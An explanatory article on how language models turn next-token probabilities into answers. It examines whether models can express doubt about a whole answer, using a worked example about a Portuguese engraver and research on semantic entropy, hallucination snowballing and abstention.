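# Can a language model say "I don't know" about a whole answer?

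## How does a language model turn probabilities into an answer?

A language model is a computer system that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous collections of text. People who ask these assistants factual questions sometimes get a fluent, specific and false answer when "I don't know" would have served them better. A model generates its reply one small piece at a time, with a probability for each piece, and people disagree about whether uncertainty about the next piece can ever amount to uncertainty about the whole answer.

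### Tokens and the next-token distribution

The pieces are tokens, which the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. Software splits the text into tokens before the network processes it, because no list of whole words could include every new name and technical term. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, builds its vocabulary from character sequences that occur often. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers in other fields, gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, of which roughly 30 to 40 per cent are fragments of words.

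Most common English words are a single token, while rare words, jargon and proper nouns are split into several. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show the company name DeepSeek, written in capitals, split into D/EEP/SEE/K. Factual questions very often ask for a name, so the model often writes the most important part of its reply in several tokens.

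At each position, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a simplified four-word vocabulary. The next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08.

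### Sampling and temperature

Some rule then has to pick one token from the distribution. The simplest rule, which Jurafsky and Martin call greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token. The same context therefore always yields the same string, and the text tends to be generic and repetitive. Most systems instead sample, which means they pick a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "all" would come up 44 times in a hundred and "that" 8 times.

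The chosen token joins the context, and the network computes a new distribution for the next position. If a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should have a high probability as the first token of the reply. Once "Charles" is in the context, "Darwin" becomes the likely continuation. This process repeats until the sampler picks a special token that marks the end of the response. From the second token onwards, each distribution depends on the network's own output as well as the user's question, so if the sampler happens to pick an unlikely token, that token affects everything after it.

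Sampling can also produce different answers to the same question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token distribution before sampling. The system divides every logit *u* by the temperature *T* and only then applies softmax:

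P(token *i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ / *T*)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, four words have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers the probability of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10, the four probabilities lie between 0.23 and 0.27, which is close to choosing a word at random with equal chances. Logits can't be divided by zero, so by convention a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding. Barolo suggests 0.3 to 0.7 for work that needs consistent output, such as classification, and 1.0 to 1.5 for exploring possibilities.

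Many systems also cut off the tail of the distribution before sampling, keeping only the *k* most likely tokens (top-k sampling) or the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a given threshold (top-p sampling). Each token in the tail is improbable, but there are so many that unrestricted sampling would pick one often enough to spoil the text.

### The probability of a whole response

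Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the complete response. This is the chain rule of probability. For a response of *n* tokens, with the prompt taken as given,

P(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given that the text so far is". Jurafsky and Martin work the rule through on a very small model built from restaurant enquiries in Berkeley, California. The probability of "I want English food" is 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031. The last factor is the probability that the sentence stops after "food". That old type of model looks back only one word, so each factor is an approximation. A large language model conditions each factor on all the text in its context, and *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) gives the same product for models of this kind.

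The stopping symbol puts sentences of all lengths in a single probability distribution, so a short response can be compared with a long one. Without it, the probabilities of all one-word sentences would sum to one, those of all two-word sentences would also sum to one, and so on for every length. Long responses still end up with tiny probabilities, because each is a product of many factors that are at most one. Programs therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying, and a small product does not by itself indicate doubt.

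The rule also works in the other direction. Kalai and colleagues point out that any distribution over whole texts fixes a distribution over continuations for every opening that can occur. Next-token distributions and a distribution over complete responses are therefore two descriptions of the same object. In their view, leaving computation aside, it matters no more that a model predicts word by word than that a person speaks one word at a time. Computation does matter, though, because the full list of possible responses is far too long to write out.

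### Base models and post-trained models

The probabilities come from training, which for a modern model happens in stages. In pretraining, the network receives billions or trillions of tokens of running text, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Jurafsky and Martin quote an early GPT model that was told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and instead continued with a similar instruction about the theory of gravity.

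Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin list three steps:

- instruction tuning, which continues the training on a collection of instructions with suitable responses;
- preference alignment, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the one that people (or another model) preferred;
- reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result and reward a correct one.

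After post-training, a model still produces next-token distributions and a sampler still picks from them, but the probabilities have changed, including the probability of "I don't know". The effect of preference data on that probability can be haphazard, as shown by two pairs of responses that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public preference dataset. In the first pair, the question is what malaria is, and the rejected response is a plain statement of not knowing. In the second, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, and the chosen response opens with "I don't really know" before making a false claim about bottled foods. The people or models that rank such pairs compare the two texts without checking what the model could have answered.

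### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster, a comparison that goes back to a 1982 paper by Dawid. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain, and if the same holds for every other figure the forecaster uses. Calibration can't be judged from a single day or from a single question put to a language model.

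Calibration differs from knowledge. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Conversely, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) notes that a model whose top answer is always right can still be badly calibrated, for instance if it gives those answers a probability of only 0.60. A model's confidence can also be measured for the next token, for an exact string, or for an answer regardless of wording, and good calibration on one of these does not by definition imply good calibration on the others. The same paper finds that base models are well calibrated on the meaning of their answers, although their training scored them only on tokens.

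The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as refusal to answer a query, typically opening with "I don't know". It counts refusals on grounds of harm as well as those that come from lack of knowledge, and it allows for partial abstention, where the response disclaims knowledge but then offers a guess. What counts as abstention varies between studies. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests how models handle questions they should not answer directly, uses a second language model as judge. The judge's instructions accept "I am not sure" and other expressions of high uncertainty, but exclude a response that answers the question as written without sufficient caveats, so a hedged guess could count either way. Below, abstention means declining to answer because of lack of knowledge, unless a study counts differently.

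Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as one possible response to a prompt, alongside the right answer and all the wrong ones. The probabilities of all these responses add up to one.

### An invented example

Suppose someone asks a model where an obscure Portuguese engraver was born. Across all wordings, the model answers Porto with probability 0.40, Portimão with 0.25, Braga with 0.20, and "I don't know" with 0.15. It gives each city as a bare name half the time and in a sentence the other half. "I don't know" has only one wording, so there are seven possible responses.

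| Response | First token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Porto | Port | 0.200 |
| She was born in Porto | She | 0.200 |
| Portimão | Port | 0.125 |
| She was born in Portimão | She | 0.125 |
| Braga | Bra | 0.100 |
| She was born in Braga | She | 0.100 |
| I don't know | I | 0.150 |

The tokens and probabilities in this example are simplified. A real vocabulary might split the names in other places, and it often has different tokens for a word at the start of a text and the same word after a space. A real model would also spread some probability over thousands of other responses.

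The probability of each first token is the sum of the probabilities of the responses that begin with it. Three responses begin with "She", so its probability is 0.200 + 0.125 + 0.100 = 0.425. "Port" has 0.200 + 0.125 = 0.325, "Bra" has 0.10 and "I" has 0.15. If the sampler picks "Port", only two responses remain possible, and the next token is "o" with probability 0.200 / 0.325 = 0.615 or "imão" with probability 0.385. If it picks "She", the next words are certain to be "was born in". Then comes "Port" with probability 0.325 / 0.425 = 0.765 or "Bra" with probability 0.235. After "Port", "o" and "imão" have the same probabilities as before.

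Greedy decoding takes "She", then "Port", then "o", and writes "She was born in Porto". By the chain rule, this response has a probability of 0.425 × 0.765 × 0.615 = 0.200, which matches the table. Bare "Porto" is equally likely, and no response is more likely. But greedy decoding does not always find the most likely response. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes the possible responses as a tree that branches at every token, in which a probable first branch need not lead to a probable whole sentence. Suppose the 0.425 probability of "She" were split evenly among sentences naming five different towns, so that each had a probability of 0.085. "She" would still be the most likely first token, so greedy decoding would produce one of these sentences, even though bare "Porto" would be more likely at 0.200.

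Systems also apply temperature one token at a time. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) shows that rescaling each token's distribution is not equivalent to rescaling the distribution over whole responses. The two ways of saying Porto each start with a probability of 0.200. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole responses would raise both to 0.26. Applying it token by token raises the bare name to 0.24 and the sentence to 0.37, because "She" was the more likely first token. It also changes the probability of "I don't know".

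Suppose now that the user sees one response, "She was born in Porto". Three separate questions arise about the doubt behind it.

1. Does the distribution contain confidence in the whole answer? Here the figure would be 0.40 for Porto, and no single step of the sampling shows that number.
2. Does the model act on that confidence by abstaining? A model with 0.40 on its best answer might write "I don't know" every time, never, or, like this one, in 15 responses out of 100.
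3. Does one response display it? "She was born in Porto" reads the same whether Porto had 0.40 or 0.99.

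## Why might a model be able to hesitate only inside a word?

Some people hold that a language model has no confidence in its answer as a whole, because its probabilities only ever concern the next token. Orphée Nessim, in the forum essay *Why LLMs Have No Architecture for “I Don’t Know”*, asks whether a standard model can distinguish not knowing an answer from being unsure which token comes next. Nessim concludes that it can't, and that the cause is the mathematics of the output layer, not poor training. The essay's author has no formal background in the field and has not tested its claims, but researchers accept much of what the argument starts from. In its strongest form it has four premises:

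1. At each step, the only doubt in the model's output is the spread of probability over possible next tokens.
2. The sampler replaces that spread with one token, however flat the spread was.
3. The token joins the context, and nothing in the text marks how doubtful it was.
4. The spread mixes doubt about wording with doubt about fact.

A model can therefore hesitate only over its next token, rather than over its answer as a whole. Names often split into several tokens, so some of that hesitation occurs in the middle of a word.

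### How the doubt narrows

Researchers usually measure the spread of a next-token distribution by its entropy:

H = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It is one bit for an even choice between two tokens and two bits for an even choice among four. In the example of the Portuguese engraver, it falls quickly once the sampler has picked "Port":

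| Text so far | Possible next tokens | Entropy | Probability that the answer will be Porto |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | She 0.425, Port 0.325, I 0.15, Bra 0.10 | 1.79 bits | 0.40 |
| Port | o 0.615, imão 0.385 | 0.96 bits | 0.615 |
| Porto | end of response 1.00 | 0 bits | 1.00 |

At the start, Braga and "I don't know" have a combined probability of 0.35. After "Port", their probability is zero in this simplified example, and the only remaining uncertainty is between "o" and "imão". Once the model writes "o", the probability of Porto has risen from 0.40 to 1, although the model has received no new information about the engraver.

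The sampler works the same way however flat the distribution is. If a model gave all 365 days of the year equal probability as someone's birthday, the entropy would be about 8.5 bits and the distribution would reflect the model's ignorance, but the sampler would still print one date. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai look like draws from a wide distribution of this kind, but a reader who saw only one of them would see no sign of uncertainty.

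However, hesitation in the middle of a word is not typical. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy at more than a million positions in text that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from an American mathematics competition. The entropy was below 0.01 at just over half of these positions. The tokens with the lowest average entropy were often word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Those with the highest were words such as "however", "thus" and "suppose", which Wang and colleagues call forks because they steer the reasoning in different directions. Lowering the temperature only at the forks hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it only at the other positions.

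Short factual answers may have more doubt inside words than competition mathematics, which contains few rare names. But almost any kind of token can be a fork, where a different token would have led to a very different text. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* reports examples at punctuation marks.

### Doubt about wording and doubt about fact

The fourth premise rests on a distinction between uncertainty over tokens and uncertainty over claims. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) draws this distinction. According to the paper, the probabilities of a model such as GPT-3 represent uncertainty over tokens, which are ways of expressing a claim. A person who says a vaccine is likely to be effective is expressing confidence about the vaccine, not about the wording. If a claim has many paraphrases, each can have a low probability even though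 the model gives no weight to any rival claim.

Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about the answer can produce the same entropy over the first token. Suppose one model always answers Porto, half the time with the bare name and half the time with a full sentence. Its first token is "Port" or "She", each with probability 0.5. Another model always gives a bare name, but splits its probability evenly between Porto and Braga, so its first token is "Port" or "Bra", also with probability 0.5 each. Both distributions have an entropy of one bit, but only the second model is uncertain about where the engraver was born.

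Lin and colleagues note in a footnote that one can sometimes add up the probabilities of all the paraphrases of a claim. This is easy in the engraver example, where Porto has two wordings at 0.20 each. But they warn that a complex claim has so many paraphrases that it is hard to delimit the set. They instead trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words.

Much of the spread does seem to concern wording. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning (2025)* found that fewer than 10 per cent of the high-entropy tokens in reasoning text served to plan the solution, and most of the others only varied the phrasing. Many high-entropy tokens therefore lead back to the same line of reasoning, which qualifies the description of them as forks.

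In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the unpredictability of text itself. Their blog post on the work gives an example of each. If a model writes that Vänern, which is actually in Sweden, is the largest lake in Finland, and "Finland" had a probability of 5 per cent, the low probability is a sign that the model may be wrong. The same probability for "lakes" in a sentence saying that Sweden has beautiful lakes is no cause for concern, because the rest may have gone to "landscapes", "cities" and other words that fit equally well.

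Nobody has a list of which tokens in ordinary text are knowable, so the researchers used a larger model as a stand-in. When a small model was uncertain about the next token and the large one was almost certain, the researchers counted the small model's uncertainty as ignorance. When both models were uncertain, the researchers counted it as free choice. In the main test, the small model was a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the large one had 30 or 65 billion, and the text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. The researchers kept only positions where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They also balanced the two groups by the preceding token, so that a classifier could not succeed by relying on cues such as a full stop, which almost anything can follow.

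They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the small model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. At test time the probe had no access to the large model. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe's AUROC was 0.94 with the 30-billion-parameter model as the reference and 0.93 with the larger one. A threshold on the small model's own entropy reached only 0.54. That baseline was bound to do badly because the test held entropy within a narrow band, but for the same reason, the probe's success shows that it was using information that entropy did not capture. Probes trained on Wikipedia also worked on computer code, European Parliament proceedings and question-and-answer forums, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.88 for the LLaMA models.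 For a pair of Pythia models, the AUROC on code was only 0.67.

A second method did not need a large model. The researchers completed a prompt with one of the small model's own candidate tokens, put the completed text before the original prompt, and checked whether the model copied that token. They reasoned that a model would copy more readily when it lacks a fact than when many continuations are acceptable. The method's AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.71 on LLaMA models, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy alone, but the method failed on Pythia models.

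The main test was easier than real use because it left out positions where the large model's entropy fell between the two groups. With those included, accuracy dropped from about 85 to about 75 per cent in one comparison. The labels are also less reliable for obscure facts. If neither model has learned where the engraver was born, both have high entropy, and the method mislabels this lack of knowledge as a free choice of words.

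The fourth premise is therefore true of the next-token distribution, but the network contains more information than the distribution it produces. Nessim concedes this and argues that the failure occurs only at the output layer.

### Errors that build on errors

Once a doubtful token is in the context, the model's distributions over later tokens can look quite confident. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied responses from three Llama 2 models and one Mistral model in which annotators had marked hallucinations, or stretches of false or unsupported text. Entropy separated hallucinated tokens from sound ones with an AUROC close to 0.8 at the first token of a stretch, but barely above 0.5, which is chance level, at later tokens. The signal at the first token also varied heavily between responses.

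*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a similar pattern in the newer Qwen3 models. Entropy jumped at the start of a fabricated claim and then fell by half within one token. The model's disagreement with a larger reference model took three to five tokens to fall by half, so the model's own distribution looked normal again while its predictions still differed from the larger model's.

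A false token can also lead to further false claims. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) call this snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT 1,500 yes/no questions. A third asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and a third whether a list of flights connected two cities. The researchers chose problems they expected models of this type could not solve in one step. Both models still opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was right on 16.6 per cent of the questions and ChatGPT on 39.9 per cent.

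After giving a wrong answer, the models always justified it. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9677 is prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745. When shown their own false supporting claims in a new session, GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent of them and ChatGPT 67 per cent. The models could recognise most of these claims as false, but they made them anyway because their first word had already committed them to an answer.

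Higher temperatures did not help, but asking the models to think step by step before answering removed the errors on senators and cut the error rate to at most 10 per cent on primes and 30 per cent on flights. In about 95 per cent of the cases where GPT-4 still failed, a mistake in its reasoning had led to further mistakes.

The questions in that study were designed to provoke the effect, and the models are old, but snowballing also appears in ordinary long answers from newer models. Chakrabarti found that the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was 1.08 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. Hard topics could produce such a ratio without any snowballing, since every claim on a hard topic is more likely to be false, but the effect remained when Chakrabarti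 looked only at responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims. The preprint's statement that bigger models are less reliable is too strong, because on one of its benchmarks the share of supported claims rose from 37 per cent for the smallest model to 65 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter one.

*From Architecture to Output (2026)* gives a rough idea of how common the pattern is. Three models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, produced 600 answers at temperature 0. In 128 of them, the model stated a wrong fact and then built at least one claim on it. The researchers later excluded 17 of these because the model had hedged or refused.

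A model can't delete a token, but it can write that it was wrong. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning (2025)* planted errors in models' reasoning and found some self-correction in every model it tested, including models without special training for reasoning. Some models wrote that they might have made a mistake and that they wanted to check. But *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning (2025)* finds that the first step of reasoning strongly influences the final answer, and argues that earlier work overstated reasoning models' ability to correct themselves. *PHRBench (2026)* tested how 18 models handle a false premise that has entered their reasoning. Explicit correction was fairly infrequent, though more common in larger models, and a model that corrected the premise did not always reach the right answer.

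Whether a model can go back also depends on how it generates text. DiffusionGemma fills in a whole block of tokens over several rounds and can change earlier ones. In an example from *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma? (2026)*, the model was told to give its answer before its reasoning. It first answered 9, which was wrong, then changed the answer to 8 once the reasoning further down was complete. In other cases, it settled on an early answer and did not correct it.

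### Does the conclusion follow?

All four premises are broadly true of ordinary models, but they describe a single step and a single sample, while the conclusion is about the distribution over whole responses. A property of every step need not be a property of their product.

The hesitation after "Port" shows the gap in the argument. The model is choosing between "o" and "imão", and so between Porto and Portimão, two towns about 500 kilometres apart. Its doubt concerns the whole answer, even though it appears inside a word. Ahdritz and colleagues remark in a footnote that one can arguably often find the single token at which a model commits itself to something it is unsure about. How the software splits the text determines where that token falls, but not what the doubt is about.

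The premises also allow "I don't know" to be the most probable response at the first token, when every response is still possible. Suppose further training raised its probability from 0.15 to 0.60 and reduced all the other responses in proportion. The first-token probabilities would then be 0.60 for "I", 0.20 for "She", 0.15 for "Port" and 0.05 for "Bra". Greedy decoding would write "I don't know", and sampling would do so 60% of the time. This model satisfies every premise of the argument and still abstains on the question as a whole. The tokens after "I" are certain, so a response can express doubt even when the entropy of all its remaining tokens is zero.

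Nessim replies that a trained "I don't know" is only a learned pattern of text, produced by the same mechanism as any other continuation. That is true, but it is equally true of a correct "Porto". We can't tell from the mechanism alone whether the model says "I don't know" when it would otherwise be wrong, which is what matters. Developers can also build the option in more directly. *I Don’t Know (2024)* adds a dedicated "don't know" token to the vocabulary and changes the training objective so that the model shifts probability to that token when it is uncertain about the next one.

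A reader who sees one response without its probabilities generally can't tell how uncertain the model was. Even a reader who has the probabilities can be misled by the later ones, because the model calculates them with its earlier choices already fixed.

The strong conclusion would hold only if three more things were true. First, the total probability of all the wordings of an answer would have to be unrelated to whether the answer is right. Second, either the network's state before the first token would not differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't, or no training could connect that difference to "I don't know". Third, the model would have to be unable to withdraw an answer once it had begun it.

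The cases of self-correction already contradict the last of these, at least for some errors. The probe results make it less likely that the network's state is uninformative, although they concern single tokens in running text rather than answers to questions. To find out whether the summed probabilities are informative, researchers have to calculate them for many questions and compare them with the correct answers.

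## How can token probabilities be combined into confidence in a whole answer?

Confidence in a whole answer takes two steps to calculate. Multiplying token probabilities gives the probability of each response, and adding up the responses that mean the same gives the probability of the answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define the sum as

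P(*c* | *x*) = Σ P(*s* | *x*), over all responses *s* with the meaning *c*

where *x* is the question and P(*s* | *x*) is the probability of a response. The probabilities of all the meanings together form the answer distribution.

In the example of the Portuguese engraver, the two wordings of Porto have probabilities of 0.20 each, which add up to 0.40. Semantic confidence is the probability of the most likely answer, which here is Porto, at 0.40.

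### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the wording

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the answer distribution. For Porto, Portimão, Braga and "I don't know" it is

−(0.40 log₂ 0.40 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 0.20 log₂ 0.20 + 0.15 log₂ 0.15) = 1.90 bits

Unlike semantic confidence, semantic entropy reflects how a model spreads probability among the answers other than its best one. A model might give its best answer a probability of 0.40 and split the remaining 0.60 evenly between two other answers, or among sixty at 0.01 each. Semantic confidence is 0.40 in both cases, but semantic entropy is 1.57 bits with two other answers and 4.52 bits with sixty.

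The entropy of the engraver's seven full responses is higher, at 2.75 bits. The first token contributes 1.79 bits, and the later tokens, weighted by how often the model reaches them, contribute the other 0.96. The total can also be divided into 1.90 bits of doubt about the answer and 0.85 bits of doubt about the wording. The wording contributes 0.85 bits because the model names a city 85 per cent of the time and then chooses evenly between two wordings. The fourth premise is correct that token probabilities mix these two kinds of doubt, but grouping the responses by meaning separates them.

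Grouping also distinguishes the two models whose first token had an entropy of 1 bit. Semantic entropy is 0 bits for the model that always answers Porto and 1 bit for the model that splits its answers between Porto and Braga.

The wording part seems to contain little useful information. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, measured it in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found only a weak correlation with whether the answer was right. They also point out that the meaning distribution requires a rule from outside the model for deciding when two responses mean the same thing; the remaining steps are arithmetic.

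### Scores from a single response

The simplest score is the probability of the response the model wrote, called the sequence probability. It takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes the token probabilities. But it covers only one wording of the answer, and it tends to be lower for longer responses.

Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For a response of *n* tokens, this length-normalised probability is P(*s* | *x*)^(1/*n*). Farquhar and colleagues note that the correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. It can go wrong, as in the engraver example. If "Braga" consists of the tokens "Bra" and "ga", and the end marker doesn't count, the scores are as follows.

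| Response | Sequence probability | Length-normalised probability | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porto | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| She was born in Porto | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Braga | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| She was born in Braga | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

The words "was born in" are certain once the model has written "She", so they raise the average but give no information about the engraver. The sentence about Braga therefore scores higher than the bare name Porto, although the answer Porto is twice as likely.

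A rare word can cause the opposite error by pulling down the score of an otherwise confident response (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025, *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*). If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one correct but unusual word has 0.01, the length-normalised probability is 0.63 instead of 0.99. One remedy is to give more weight to the tokens that matter most to the answer. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, trained a separate network to estimate these weights and found that they improved scores based on a single response.

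### Semantic entropy from several samples

In practice, researchers estimate the answer distribution from a sample of responses. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Nature* the following year. The method has three steps:

1. Sample several responses to the same question.
2. Group the responses by meaning.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group, rescale them to sum to one, and compute the entropy.

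For the second step, a language model judges whether one response entails another, that is, whether the second must be true if the first is. Two responses go in the same group if each entails the other. The model's input also includes the question, because "Paris" entails nothing without a question such as "What is the capital of France?" A simpler version of the third step counts the responses in each group without using their probabilities. It works for models whose token probabilities aren't available, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

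They focused on confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model might sometimes name the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one, depending only on the sampler's random numbers.

The main test used 400 questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. Six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, answered each question in one sentence. The researchers withheld the background passages supplied with some questions, because the models made too few errors with them. For each question they drew ten responses at a temperature of 1 to measure entropy, and one at 0.1 as the model's best answer. GPT-3.5 judged entailment, and GPT-4 compared the best answer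 with the reference answer.

Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790. Three other methods did worse:

- Entropy over the exact wording, with length normalisation, reached 0.691.
- P(True) reached 0.698. This method shows the model its own sampled answers and uses the probability that it then calls the best one true.
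- A classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.687.

The comparison between semantic entropy and wording entropy is the most informative, because both methods start from the same samples and differ mainly in how they group them. Semantic entropy was clearly better than chance, so the summed probabilities of an answer's wordings are related to whether the answer is right. This contradicts the first of the three further assumptions that the argument for word-level hesitation needed.

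Semantic entropy can be applied to a long response by splitting it into claims and scoring each one. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over that claim's questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

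The approach is less useful for tasks in which a model takes many actions. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested several uncertainty measures on 15 combinations of model and task set and found that they predicted failure poorly until the task was nearly over.

### Deciding which responses mean the same

Semantic entropy is accurate only if the judge groups the answers correctly. If the judge failed to match "Porto" with "She was born in Porto", and made the same mistake with the other cities, the estimate for the engraver would rise from 1.90 to 2.75 bits and the confidence in Porto would fall from 0.40 to 0.20. Farquhar and colleagues report a mistake of this kind, in which LLaMA 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The judge put these in different groups, so the method wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

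Hoche and colleagues argue that grouping is the main weakness of such methods. They tested common ways of comparing answers on sets of 1,000 pairs. Models trained to detect entailment gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital. General-purpose sentence encoders, which turn texts into lists of numbers to compare them by distance, made the opposite error. They gave 0.91 to pairs that were identical except for the key fact, because most of the words matched. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also groups answers by distances between encodings, so its results depend on how well its encoder separates contradictory answers.

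Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder to detect whether two answers to a question state the same fact. Adding it to existing methods improved the results in 120 of 126 settings, and the best combination reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. To build their training data, they assumed that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which isn't true for open-ended questions.

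*Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (Park and Cho, 2025) gives the example of asking for one way to measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. A well-informed model might describe supernovae in one sample and gravitational lensing in the next. Both answers are right but differ in meaning, so semantic entropy is high even though the model isn't ignorant. The reverse can happen with questions about chance. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney and Wails (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat on ten tasks such as rolling a die. The models always gave a possible outcome, but their token probabilities consistently differed from the true odds.

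"I don't know" also needs a separate rule, because a model that always gave this response would have a semantic entropy of zero and a semantic confidence of 1, and would look perfectly certain. In the biography test, Farquhar and colleagues treated the uncertainty as maximal whenever more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". Another option is to exclude the abstentions. Porto would then have 0.40 / 0.85 = 0.47 of the responses that name a city, but that figure omits the model's 15 per cent abstention rate. Reporting the abstention rate alongside Porto's share of the remaining responses avoids both problems.

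### The cost of repeated sampling

The counting method estimates an answer's probability as its share of the samples. For *n* samples and a true probability *p*, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). Porto's true probability is 0.40, so the standard error is 0.15 with 10 samples and 0.07 with 50. An estimate from 10 samples will often fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.55. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

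Small samples also miss some answers. "I don't know" has a probability of 0.15, so the chance that it never appears in ten samples is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 per cent. These omissions make the model look more certain than it is. For the engraver, semantic entropy estimated by counting ten samples would average about 1.65 bits instead of 1.90. With 50 samples, it would average about 1.86.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found the same bias in five real models by comparing small samples with samples of 100. It used a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen from the number they have seen only once. Similarly, if many answers turn up only once in ten samples, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. The correction brought the ten-sample estimate closer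 to the 100-sample value in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The estimated number of distinct answers, without calculating entropy, also detected wrong responses as well as or better than many more complicated methods.

Ten samples were enough for an AUROC of 0.79 partly because ranking questions by uncertainty doesn't require an exact confidence for each one. Determining whether the confidence in a single answer is 0.40 or 0.60 takes many more samples.

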